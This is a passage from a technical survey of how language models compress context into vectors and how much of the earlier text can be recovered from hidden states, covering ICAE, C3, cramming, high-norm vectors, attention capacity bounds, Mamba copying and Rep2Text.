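The encoder and decoder start as the same language model, and the decoder never changes. To compress a 512-token passage, the encoder gets a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of trainable weights added to the model's frozen ones, and trainable embeddings for 128 new "memory tokens". Together these add about 1% to the parameter count.

1. Put the 128 memory tokens after the passage, where they can attend to all of it.
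2. Run the encoder once over all 640 positions.
3. Keep the final hidden states at the 128 memory positions and discard everything else, including the KV cache.
4. Give these 128 vectors to the frozen decoder as input vectors.
5. Add a prompt as ordinary text, and let the decoder generate.

Pretraining has two objectives. For reconstruction, a special marker after the vectors tells the decoder to repeat the passage. If m stands for the vectors and w₁ to w_L for the passage's tokens, the loss is

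L_AE = −Σ log P(wᵢ | m, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

For continuation, the loss L_LM is the cross-entropy of the text that comes after the passage in the original document. Training minimizes a weighted sum:

λ · L_AE + (1 − λ) · L_LM

Values of λ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. The gradient passes back through the frozen decoder into the encoder's adapter, so the encoder learns to produce vectors that this decoder can use. Ge and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder on 240,000 examples, each with a passage, a prompt about it and an answer from GPT-4.

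### Reconstruction by passage length

With LLaMA-7B and 128 vectors, the pretrained ICAE reproduced passages of up to 300 tokens almost perfectly. Quality began to fall beyond 400 tokens. At 500 tokens, the median BLEU score, which measures overlap in short word sequences, was still above 0.98, but the median exact-match score, which measures the share of the passage before the first error, was only about 0.6. A typical output was therefore correct for about the first 300 tokens.

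Fourfold compression therefore returns a text that is nearly right. Reliable word-for-word recovery stops at about 300 tokens, or 2.3 tokens per vector.

Fourfold compression also makes answers worse, as judged by GPT-4, which compared Llama-2-7B-chat's answers from the vectors with its answers from the full passage of about 512 tokens.

| Vectors | Answer from vectors better | Answer from full text better | Tie |
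|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22.0% | 22.2% | 55.8% |
| 128 | 19.6% | 45.4% | 35.0% |
| 64 | 13.6% | 51.6% | 34.8% |

The vectors matched the full text only at twofold compression. However, answers from 128 vectors did better than answers from a 128-token summary written by GPT-4, winning 34% of comparisons and losing 18%.

The ICAE fails completely on random tokens, with a BLEU score of 0.2 compared with 99.3 for normal text. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that language models memorize much as people do, but counting bits gives a simpler explanation. LLaMA-7B's perplexity on ordinary text is about 9, or 3.2 bits per token, so a vector that encodes four tokens must supply about 13 bits. For four random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, it must supply about 60 bits. The reported loss on random text, 4.55 nats per token, implies that each vector supplied about 34 of those 60 bits, if all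 tokens were equally likely. The encoder therefore passed on more information about random text than about normal text, but still too little to reconstruct it.

Both amounts are tiny compared with the roughly 4,870 bits that a crammed vector supplies to Llama-3.1-8B.

### AutoCompressors and xRAG

The AutoCompressor, which Chevalier and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses a long document in stages. The model reads one segment followed by learned summary tokens, and the hidden states at those tokens become summary vectors. It then reads the next segment with the summary vectors prepended as a soft prompt. A detail from the first segment can affect the third only if the summary vectors retain it. Ge and colleagues note that the language model has to be tuned to use these vectors.

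xRAG (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) goes much further and replaces a whole document with one input vector. It starts from the embedding that a search engine already stores for the document. A small network converts this embedding into a vector the language model can take as input. The search model and the language model both stay frozen, so the network can't restore anything the search embedding left out.

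The table draws on a comparison of earlier designs by Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*.

| | ICAE | AutoCompressor | xRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | a passage of up to 512 tokens | a long document, one segment at a time | a document's search embedding |
| What training changes | a LoRA adapter and the memory tokens | the language model (all of OPT, a LoRA adapter for Llama 2) | a two-layer network |
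| What the decoder receives | 128 vectors | summary vectors from earlier segments | one vector |

*Frozen LLMs are Native Decoders for High-Norm Semantic Vectors* (Zeng and Tan, 2026) lists scores for all three on four question-answering benchmarks. The average F1 score was 60.0 with the full text, 42.0 with ICAE, 25.0 with no text, 24.4 with xRAG and 19.4 with the AutoCompressor. On average, one xRAG vector was no more useful than no document, though it helped slightly on questions from Google users. The comparison is rough because the compressors' scores come from an earlier study that used their public versions, with different underlying models.

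### The gap between encoders and per-text optimization

In early 2025, Kuratov and colleagues put the limit for lossless compression by trained encoders at about ten tokens per vector. With their own search, they reached over 1,500.

Liu and Qiu (2025) exceeded the tenfold figure in *Context Cascade Compression*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter encoder and a 3-billion-parameter decoder together on a million pages of mostly English and Chinese documents. Their system, C3, encodes each text into 32 vectors. It recovered English documents of 700 to 800 tokens with 99.7% precision, at about 24 tokens per vector. Precision fell to 98.7% at 30 tokens per vector and 93.3% at nearly 40, with errors concentrated toward the end of the text. DeepSeek-OCR, which first turns the text into an image, reached 59% precision at about 20 tokens per vector.

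C3 narrows the gap, but the frozen Llama-3.2-3B, a decoder of similar size, can still reproduce 1,024 tokens from a single crammed vector. That is about 34 times as many as C3 gets from each vector at 98.7% precision.

Cramming, which optimizes the vectors for each text by gradient descent, works even with decoders not trained for the task, so the decoder can't be the main obstacle. Vectors that let the decoder reproduce the text exist, but the encoders don't find them. This could be because their training rewards usefulness over exact wording, because they compute the vectors in one pass instead of thousands of gradient steps, or because they have to work on texts they weren't trained on.

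### Which explanation fits the evidence

The training objective affects what the vectors keep. In early experiments, Li, McLeish and colleagues trained a compressor only to reconstruct text. It did so with almost no loss, but the vectors were useless for any other task, even when the decoder stayed frozen. A compressor trained only to predict the following text produced vectors that the decoder could use for other tasks, but they often lost exact strings.

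However, C3 was trained only for reconstruction and fell below 99% at 30 tokens per vector. A mixed objective therefore can't explain the gap between 30 and 1,000 tokens per vector, though it may explain why ICAE reaches only four.

*GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that encoders perform worse because they get no feedback on the particular text they are encoding. Small models were given a list of key–value pairs to store in a few input vectors. The model then lost access to the list and had to supply the value for one key. Ordinary encoders wrote the vectors in a forward pass, while the GradMem method started from a learned set of vectors and improved them with up to five gradient steps on the reconstruction loss for that list.

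With the same number of vectors, GradMem stored more pairs than the forward-only encoders. Even one gradient step could beat one forward pass, and more steps kept raising GradMem's capacity. The forward-only encoders had small or inconsistent gains when they reprocessed the list several times, so extra computation alone isn't enough. A gradient step depends on which parts of the text the vectors still fail to reproduce, and a forward pass doesn't have that information.

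These experiments used short random strings and a four-layer model. Unlike cramming, GradMem also trains the model beforehand so that a few steps are enough.

An encoder uses the same weights for every input, so it can't do as well on each one as a separate optimization would. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) describes this problem for variational autoencoders, a related type of model. It calls the difference the amortization gap and cites earlier findings that this gap is often the largest source of error.

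The third explanation, generalization, has been tested directly once. *CoRoVA* (2025), which presents a code-completion system, made crammed vectors for a set of texts and trained a small network to predict them. The network could fit a small number of training examples but didn't learn a mapping that worked more widely. This suggests that a single pass can output a crammed vector, and that the hard part is computing one for a new text. The paper attributes the difficulty to the shape of the vector space, where a small change to a vector often produces a completely different text.

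They made the task unnecessarily hard by training the network to match one particular vector per text, although many unrelated vectors would have worked equally well. ICAE and C3 avoid this by training through the decoder, so any vector that reproduces the text is acceptable. The failure therefore doesn't rule out a learned encoder, which Mezentsev and Oseledets consider possible for their one-pass vectors.

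The lack of feedback on a new text is the best-supported explanation, but how much of the shortfall it explains is unknown. More training might also help, because *Know Your Limits* (2025) found text autoencoders inefficient to train even with fairly mild compression. A cleaner test would train one encoder through a frozen decoder on a few hundred texts until it stopped improving. The problem would be generalization if the encoder approached the cramming limit on those texts but not on new ones, and encoding in a single pass if it fell short on both.

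### Compressed vectors with very high norms

Encoders can produce vectors that look very different from word embeddings. To study these vectors, Zeng and Tan gave a frozen model an image caption with an instruction to summarize it into a token. They passed the final hidden state through a small network and fed the result back into the same frozen model as one input vector, with an instruction to reconstruct the caption. They trained only the small network, using 3.3 million captions.

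The model also received the first half of the caption and had to write the second half. With Mistral-7B, the F1 score on this task was 13.2 without the vector, 65.4 with it, and 67.3 with the full caption. Zeng and Tan describe the vector as recovering 97% of the full-text performance.

The loss is larger when measured by perplexity, which was 49.9 without the vector, 3.4 with it and 1.2 with the full caption. In bits per token, that is 5.6, 1.8 and 0.3, so the vector removed about 70% of the uncertainty. Even so, one vector carried much of a short sentence. In a separate test on 100 captions with no opening words supplied, the vector raised the overlap in individual words from 0.09 to 0.66.

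The vectors' norms, meaning their lengths as arrows in space, were far greater than those of ordinary embeddings.

| Model | Ordinary embedding | Compressed vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.54 | 299 | 194 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 199 | 214 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.38 | 279 | 202 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.17 | 236 | 1,386 |

Zeng and Tan tested whether the norm matters on a second compressor, which writes documents into one vector for every four tokens. They shrank its vectors without changing their direction. Scores on all four question-answering benchmarks fell as the norm decreased, and were close to zero at a tenth of the original norm. They call high norm an "enabling factor" and leave open whether high-norm vectors attract more attention or the decoder ignores low-norm ones.

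Another possible explanation is that a long vector can keep its direction, and the content stored in it, through many layers. Layer normalization cancels out a vector's length, so shrinking an input vector changes very little in the first layer's attention. But the layer adds its output to the unnormalized vector. Adding an output of length 5 barely changes the direction of a vector of length 236, but it would almost completely replace the direction of one of length 0.17.

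The shrinking test shows that this encoder's vectors stop working when they are much shorter than the encoder made them. It doesn't show that every compressed vector needs a large norm, because the decoder reads Mistral's ordinary embeddings without trouble, and those are shorter than even the shrunken vectors. During training, the document vectors had average norms of roughly 15 to 40, so at a tenth of that they were still about nine times as long as ordinary embeddings, or more.

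Other compressors for frozen decoders keep their vectors' norms closer to those of ordinary embeddings. *Compressing Long Context into Answer-Aligned Memory Embeddings for LLM Inference* (2026) limits each vector's norm to about twice the average embedding norm, multiplied by a trainable factor. *LatentPress* (2026) initializes its trainable layer as the identity function, so its vectors begin close to ordinary embeddings. High norm is probably one solution that encoders find, and others may work too.

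### The strongest compressors of 2025 and 2026

The largest effort so far is the Latent Context Language Model (LCLM) by Li, McLeish and colleagues. Its 0.6-billion-parameter encoder reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The system averages the encoder's final hidden states over each block of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, and a small network converts each average into an input vector for a 4-billion-parameter decoder. The researchers used nearly 400 billion training tokens for each block size. They trained the decoder as well, because frozen decoders did substantially worse in early experiments.

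The table compares scores from the full text with scores from compressed vectors. RULER is a set of synthetic tests, many of which require finding exact strings planted in a long text. LongHealth consists of multiple-choice questions about patient records.

| Compressor | Decoder | Tokens per vector | Test | Full text | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Tan | frozen | 4 | SQuAD | 73.2 | 73.0 |
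| Zeng and Tan | frozen | 4 | HotPotQA | 65.6 | 36.0 |
| Zeng and Tan | frozen | 16 | SQuAD | 73.2 | 57.4 |
| LCLM | trained | 16 | LongHealth | 76.8 | 66.3 |
| LCLM | trained | 16 | GSM8K math problems | 93.3 | 81.3 |
| LCLM | trained | 16 | RULER, 4,000 tokens | 94.5 | 77.0 |
| LCLM | trained | 16 | RULER, 16,000 tokens | 93.5 | 67.0 |
| C3 | trained | 30 | Exact reconstruction | 100 | 98.7 |
| C3 | trained | nearly 40 | Exact reconstruction | 100 | 93.3 |

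Zeng and Tan fine-tuned their compressor on SQuAD questions, which makes its nearly perfect result on SQuAD less impressive. On HotPotQA's multi-fact questions, the compressor scored only 7 points higher than the model did with no text.

The GSM8K result is more surprising because the problems are short, nearly every number in them matters, and the LCLM compresses the whole prompt. A 96-token problem becomes six vectors, yet the model solves 81% of the problems.

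The LCLM can also compress its own reasoning as it works. On the MATH test set, it kept the question and the most recent reasoning as text and replaced older reasoning with one vector per 16 tokens. It solved 90.5% of the problems, compared with 92.5% without compression.

Each LCLM vector depends on more than the 16 tokens it replaces. When Li, McLeish and colleagues let the encoder read 256 tokens at a time instead of 16, the training loss fell considerably, although the number of vectors stayed the same. The added context helps the encoder separate information it needs to keep from information the decoder can infer.

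Some newer work aims for flexibility instead of higher compression ratios. *ARC-Encoder* (2025) trains one encoder to serve several unmodified decoders, adding less than 1% new parameters for each. ICAE remains a standard baseline, and *SeDeM* (2026) reproduces it at the original setting of 512 tokens to 128 vectors. Like 500xCompressor, *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding* (2026) gives the frozen decoder keys and values at every layer, and describes this as stronger than using input vectors.

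### Correct answers without the exact wording

The pretrained ICAE can preserve a passage's content without reproducing its exact wording. When Ge and colleagues ran the abstract of a paper on in-context learning through it, the reconstruction began "Large pretrained models" instead of "Large pretrained language models". The third word is already wrong, so the exact-match score is close to zero.

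Despite the altered wording, someone with only the reconstruction could still tell that the paper compares in-context learning to fine-tuning, which the reconstruction mentions several times. They could also tell that the researchers designed a new form of attention with momentum based on this comparison.

A third question is at which levels in-context learning resembles fine-tuning. The original abstract lists prediction, representation and attention behavior. In the reconstruction, in-context learning "behaves like us to the same extent", and the list that follows starts with "the explicit finetuning level" instead of the prediction level. The abstract gives this list only once, so the error can't be corrected from the rest of the text.

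The LCLM shows a similar pattern. At 16 tokens per vector, it keeps 86% of its full-text score on LongHealth but 72% on the longest RULER tests, though guessing also helps on LongHealth's multiple-choice questions. A patient's record may mention a diagnosis many times, while a planted string may appear only once and can't be guessed from its surroundings. To recover such details, Li, McLeish and colleagues gave the model a tool that returns the original text of any 1,024-token segment, which substantially raised its scores on the RULER tasks with planted strings.

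## How earlier text reaches a single position

Compression training explicitly trains an encoder to pack a passage into a few vectors, while ordinary language-model training does not. Information from earlier text can reach the last token's hidden state only through attention.

### What one attention head passes on

Take the sentence "The dog chased the cat yesterday". At the last position, each attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors:

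output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₆v₆, where the weights add up to 1

In Llama-3.1-8B, the model computes each value vector of 128 numbers from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. A layer's 32 heads together output 4,096 numbers, but each group of four heads shares one value vector per position, so the layer can take at most 1,024 different numbers (eight vectors of 128) from any one earlier position.

A head that puts nearly all its weight on "dog" outputs a reduced copy of the state at "dog", while one that spreads its weight outputs a blend. Suppose the value vector is (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "cat", and the head gives a weight of 0.51 to the first noun and 0.49 to the second. Its output is (0.51, 0.49) for "The dog chased the cat yesterday" and (0.49, 0.51) for "The cat chased the dog yesterday". These outputs are almost the same, and equal weights would make them identical. The output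 therefore carries information about which animals were involved but very little about which one did the chasing.

In a long text, each token changes the average less, and rounding can erase that change, as in the earlier example of 50 and 51 ones. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that with a fixed number of bits, a transformer can't attend uniformly to arbitrarily long inputs.

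Information can also reach the last position indirectly. In an early layer, the state at "chased" can record that the dog is the chaser, and in a later layer attention can carry this from "chased" to the last position. Barbero and colleagues bounded how much a small change in an earlier token can change the final state. Their bound adds up all paths from that token to the final position, weighting each path by the attention along it. In a 32-layer model, the six-word sentence has 376,992 paths to the last position from the first word, 32 from the fifth word and one from the last word.

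They suggest this helps explain why models retrieve information well from the start of a prompt. But the bound is an upper limit, and it treats the attention weights as fixed. Thousands of paths with tiny weights may still carry little information.

### How many bits one layer can deliver

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, bounded what one attention layer can gather from a text. In a two-party version of the problem, Alice has the first half of the input and Bob the second. Both know the model and the query at the position of interest, and Bob has to compute the attention output there.

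Alice doesn't need to send her text. For each head, she can add up her own tokens' weighted value vectors and send Bob the total, along with one number for normalizing the weights. Bob adds his half and finishes the calculation. With H heads, m numbers per value vector and p bits per number, the first half of the text therefore affects the result through roughly

m × p × H bits

The full proof needs slightly more precision, which adds a very slowly growing factor. For Llama-3.1-8B, the product is 128 × 16 × 32 = 65,536 bits.

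One layer can't solve a problem if Bob needs more bits than this. Sanford and colleagues give the example of checking whether a given number in a list sums to zero with two others, modulo some number M. For one layer to do this, m × p × H must grow almost in proportion to the length of the list.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a similar result for chained lookups. Suppose a prompt lists each employee's desk and each desk's phone number, then asks for Ann's number. At the last position, the model has to find Ann's desk before it can attend to the right phone entry. The theorem applies when H(m + 1)p is less than n log n, where n is the number of entries in each list. With Llama-3.1-8B's dimensions, this means lists of more than about 5,300 entries.

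These results limit what a position can compute in one layer but hardly limit how much text its state can hold. In Llama-3.1-8B, a layer can deliver 65,536 bits to a position, exactly the size of a hidden state stored at 16 bits per dimension. A passage of 16 tokens has at most 272 bits, which is less than the 2,048 bits in a single head's output, so attention's capacity can't explain why decoders recover only about half the words of such a passage.

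With more layers, a position can read from other positions that have already gathered information. Sanford and colleagues offer only an informal argument for this case. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that doesn't depend on unproven conjectures. They showed that L layers can't carry out a certain chain of L lookups in a prompt of n tokens if

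m × p × H ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

A small model with L + 1 layers can. The result shows the value of depth but has no practical bearing on models the size of Llama-3.1-8B. With that model's 65,536 bits, the two-layer version of the result applies only to prompts of at least 2^4096 tokens.

A much tighter limit applies to a class of idealized transformers with fixed-precision weights and restricted information about position. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that everything these models compute in the second half of a 2N-token input depends on at most C log N bits of information about the first half, where C depends on the model. These models therefore can't copy arbitrary strings in which runs of tokens repeat.

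### Why training seldom calls for a copy

Next-token training shapes a hidden state to be useful for predicting the next token and, through the keys and values computed from it, for predicting later tokens. Neither use usually requires the state to store the earlier text verbatim.

Suppose the sentence continues "…and then it barked". To predict "barked", the model needs information about the dog, and the position at "it" can attend to "dog" directly. A second copy of "dog" in the state at "yesterday" would add little and could interfere with other information there. By this argument, a state should contain what is useful at that point, such as the topic, the language or a likely next phrase, and few of the exact words of the earlier text.

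The argument also implies that a position will store more when later positions cannot access the original text. Results with gist tokens are consistent with this. When Mu and colleagues blocked later positions from attending to the prompt, next-token training led their models to store the instruction at the gist position.

Copying might seem to require a stored transcript even without such a block, because the model has to reproduce every token. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, trained transformers with about 160 million parameters to repeat random strings of letters. They proposed that the models use a lookup:

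1. Take the last few letters written so far.
2. Find the same run of letters in the original string.
3. Attend to the letter that follows it, and output that letter.

This method should fail if the same run of letters occurs twice with different continuations, so the researchers tested strings with such duplicates. Accuracy stayed about the same for repeated runs of up to four letters and fell for longer ones, as it would if the model looked up roughly the last five letters.

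So even when the task required the whole string, the transformer fetched it one letter at a time from earlier positions. This is good but indirect evidence for the incentive argument. The model was small and used a positional encoding designed for this kind of lookup. The test also shows only which information the model used, and its states may have contained more.

### Recurrent models have to carry the past

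Mamba and other recurrent models have no cache of earlier positions, so their fixed-size state must hold any information from earlier text that affects later outputs.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that such a model can't copy more than its state can hold. Two strings that lead to the same state also lead to the same output, so the model miscopies at least one of them. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits, and a model whose state has fewer than 1,409 bits will miscopy more than half of such strings.

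Trained recurrent models fail well before this limit. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia transformers trained on the same data. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text, but the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, copied web text far more accurately than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. The smallest Pythia was also better at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. When the researchers shuffled the words of the web text, the largest Mamba failed to copy any 300-token string correctly.

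The larger Mamba models' states had enough bits to hold these texts, and Kuratov and colleagues' cramming results show that Mamba can reconstruct a long text from one vector. The difficulty is therefore probably in storing the text in the state during a normal forward pass.

What a recurrent model stores also depends on the task. In another of Jelassi and colleagues' tasks, the model had to find a short run of letters in a string and output the letters that followed. Recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the run came after the string, but handled them perfectly when the run came first, since they could then ignore everything that didn't match.

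Mamba also has a residual stream, with a separate vector at each token, so researchers can compare what is readable there with what is readable in the recurrent state. Wang and Reid (2026) made this comparison in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* using a Jacobian lens, which uses average derivatives to estimate which words a vector makes the model more likely to output later.

One prompt given to Mamba-2 asks what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt never names Seattle, but the city can be read from both the model's recurrent state and its residual stream at the end of "Needle". In one middle layer, "Seattle" then stays the top-ranked word in the recurrent state until the prompt ends. In the residual stream, it drops out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processes "its northern border", then returns to first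 place at the final position. Someone reading only the residual stream in the middle of the question could wrongly conclude that the model no longer encoded Seattle.

Not every concept follows this pattern. In a question about the emerald birthstone, "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end but never entered the recurrent state's top 100. The model still answered correctly. Wang and Reid chose both examples to show how much concepts differ.

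A broader test used lists of 80 words. The table gives the number of earlier words that appeared in the lens's top five in at least one layer, averaged over the last quarter of the list.

| Model | Vector read | Earlier words found |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | recurrent state | 7.5 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | recurrent state | 6.7 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | recurrent state | 5.9 |
| Nemotron-3.5 (Mamba with some attention) | recurrent state | 3.1 |
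| Pythia 2.8B | residual stream | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | residual stream | 0.7 |

Pythia and Qwen have low counts, as the incentive argument predicts for single positions in a transformer. The lens didn't read the KV cache, which is a transformer's counterpart to the recurrent state, so the low counts don't show that transformers retain less of the list. The counts also depend on how many layers the lens reads. For Mamba-1, reading all 63 available layers instead of a small selection raised the count from 0.3 to 7.5.

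### When last-token states converge

Some different prompts produce nearly the same vector at the final position. The clearest case is Barbero and colleagues' theorem, which compares a long sequence with a copy that repeats its last token. At the final position, both sequences start from the same embedding, so any difference in the first layer must come from attention. That difference shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows, and the proof applies the same reasoning to each later layer.

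The theorem requires that the two sequences end in the same token and that information about position fades with distance. If the last tokens differ, the residual connection can preserve the difference. Attention patterns that depend on position can also keep the hidden states different. In the paper's counterexample, the attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one sequence and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other. At any even length, the total difference between the resulting attention weights is about 0.92 out of a possible 2.

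To look for related failures in behavior, Barbero and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones ending in zero. It began to answer "one" when the row reached around 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. It also improved when ones and zeros alternated, or when the prompt included a hint that the answer might not be 1.

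Gemini also counted poorly. The tasks were to add up a row of ones, count the ones in two kinds of digit strings, and count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly as the inputs got longer, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. For rows of around 100 ones or more, it often answered exactly 100, which suggests that it was estimating instead of counting.

These failures fit the theory but don't show that converging states caused them. The researchers measured convergence in a different model, Gemma 7B. Also, a row ending in zero differs from a row of ones in its last digit, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The hint's success also suggests that the zero was still available at its own position and that the model had attended to it too little.

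Different prompts almost surely have different last-token states, but the theorem that establishes this sets no minimum distance between the states, so they can still converge. For example, 1/n and 1/(n + 1) are never equal, but at n = 1,000 they differ by only about a millionth.

The states of ordinary passages are rarely that close. von Strauss looked for pairs of film reviews and web pages whose states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were within 0.01 of each other. In bf16, such pairs appeared in noticeable numbers only in the early layers and were gone by the middle of the network. In a small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained from scratch, the nearest neighbor of about 99% of prompts was at least a fifth of the average state's length away, and this changed little during training.

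## Recovering the preceding text from an ordinary last-token state

Zhao and colleagues built Rep2Text to test how much of a passage a second model can reconstruct from one ordinary last-token state. Rep2Text doesn't search, unlike SIPIT and the gradient-based method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also need the states at every position.

### How Rep2Text works

Suppose researchers run the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a 16-token passage and keep only the 4,096 numbers at the last token after layer 10. A small trainable network, the adapter, converts this state into 16 input vectors for the decoder, a second language model with frozen weights. Given these vectors and an ordinary prompt asking for the original text, the decoder generates a reconstruction.

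The adapter computes the i-th input vector as

xᵢ = LN(W·h + gᵢ·uᵢ)

Here h is the last-token state, uᵢ is one of 16 outputs of a two-layer network applied to h, gᵢ is a trainable number, and LN is layer normalization. If the two models have the same width, W leaves the state unchanged.

All 16 vectors depend only on h, so together they hold no more information about the passage than h does. Spreading the information across several vectors still helps the decoder. Scores rose as the number of vectors increased from one to 16, then fell at 32.

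Training the adapter on 640,000 Wikipedia passages took seven hours on two data-center GPUs. More data would probably have helped a little, since doubling the training set from 320,000 passages raised token overlap from 0.477 to 0.505. Fine-tuning the decoder as well, with another 960,000 passages, raised the share of matching words by only about 0.03.

### What the scores measure

One of the paper's examples is the start of a Wikipedia list, cut off in the middle of a word:

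- Original: "List of shipwrecks in September 1842. The list of ship"
- Reconstruction: "List of shipwrecks in January 1840. The list of ship"

| Score | What it measures | This example |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | overlap in single words, in any order | 0.80 (8 of 10 words) |
| ROUGE-2 | overlap in pairs of neighboring words | 0.67 (6 of 9 pairs) |
| ROUGE-L | longest sequence of shared words in the same order, with gaps allowed | 0.80 (8 of 10 words) |
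| BERTScore | similarity between the words' vectors in another language model | 0.99 |
| Structure | GPT-4.1-mini's rating of how well the grammar matches | 0.8 |
| Entity | its rating of how well names, places and other key items match | 0.8 |
| Topic | its rating of how well the subject matches | 1.0 |

The entity score can be high even when the names are wrong. For a page listing people called Rob James, the reconstruction listed people called Mark Jones. Its entity score was 1.0, while its ROUGE-1 was 0.4. A list of four actors also had an entity score of 1.0 with only one name correct. The score is often high when the reconstruction contains the right kind of entity, so a high score doesn't mean that a reader could learn who the passage was about.

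### Recovery by model and layer

The table shows each target model at its best layer, with Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder and 16-token passages.

| Target model | Layer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entity | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 26 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 32 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 of 28 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

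Across all combinations of target and decoder, ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.45 to 0.64. Scores for individual passages varied much more, with a standard deviation of over 0.2. Some reconstructions were perfect, while others shared only a few words with the original.

In Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 is 0.46 at layer 5, peaks at 0.48 at layers 10 and 15, and falls to 0.40 at layer 30. The topic score hardly changes, at 0.91 from layer 10 to layer 20 and 0.88 at layer 30. This may be because the last layers replace details of the earlier text with information about the next token. In Gemma-7B, ROUGE-1 instead rises from 0.45 at layer 4 to 0.64 at layer 26, so the best layer for recovering the text differs between the two models.

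The decoder doesn't have to match the target model. States from Llama-3.2-3B gave almost the same scores with the 3B model as the decoder (0.46) as with Llama-3.1-8B (0.45). Larger decoders didn't necessarily score higher. On Mistral-7B's states, both Llama decoders reached 0.52, while Qwen-2.5 decoders with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters reached 0.48, 0.47 and 0.51.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a decoder's family matters more than its size. The evidence for this is thin because they compared only two families and trained the Qwen decoders for five epochs instead of three, sometimes with different learning rates or batch sizes. The 72B Qwen decoder also came within 0.01 of the Llama decoders.

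### Recovery by length

To test longer passages, the researchers trained a separate adapter for each length. In each row of the next table, the same model is both target and decoder.

| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Entity | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
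| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Exact wording is lost much faster than the subject. Between 16 and 256 tokens, the 3B model's ROUGE-2 falls by almost three-quarters and its topic score by less than a quarter.

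ROUGE-1 overstates how well long passages are recovered, because any two long English texts share many common words. One 64-token passage was about the Advocate General for Northern Ireland. Its reconstruction described an unnamed office connected with the Scottish Parliament, yet ROUGE-1 was 0.41. By my count, 22 words match, and 18 of them are words such as "the", "of" and "not". The ROUGE-1 of 0.30 at 128 and 256 tokens may therefore be mostly chance overlap. ROUGE-2, at 0.07 to 0.08, better measures how much of the wording survives.

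### How much the decoder guesses

A language model trained on Wikipedia passages can get some words right without any information about the particular passage, because it has learned what such passages look like. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues trained one version of Rep2Text on states paired with unrelated passages. They trained another on the correct pairs, but reversed the word order of the text the decoder had to produce.

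| Training pairs | ROUGE-L | Token overlap | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.474 | 0.477 | 0.782 |
| Correct, words reversed | 0.410 | 0.423 | 0.738 |
| Random | 0.076 | 0.091 | 0.396 |

The random pairs show that learned patterns common to Wikipedia text account for only a small part of the scores on 16-token passages. They also show that a BERTScore of 0.4 corresponds to no recovery, so 0.63 for a 256-token passage indicates less recovery than the raw number suggests. The reversed version scored nearly as well as the normal one, so the decoder doesn't depend heavily on learned patterns of ordinary word order.

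The training losses give a rough estimate of how many bits the state provides about the preceding text. The loss was 1.33 per token with correct pairs of state and text, and 3.08 with random pairs. If these are ordinary cross-entropies in nats, the state removed about 2.5 bits of uncertainty per token, or 40 bits for a 16-token passage. A crammed vector supplies Llama-3.1-8B with over a hundred times as much. The 40-bit estimate is uncertain because the training procedure slightly alters the loss to discourage overconfidence, and the reported values may include that change.

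However, the random pairs can't rule out guesses based on a clue from the state. The best 64-token reconstruction in the paper's examples is the start of the article on the film *Rush Hour 2*. It gives the correct year, director, writer and star, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.84. The decoder was very probably trained on this article, so even if the state encodes little more than the film's title, the decoder could supply the rest from memory. An unrelated state wouldn't identify the film, so the random version would score badly whether the original state encodes the full passage or only the title.

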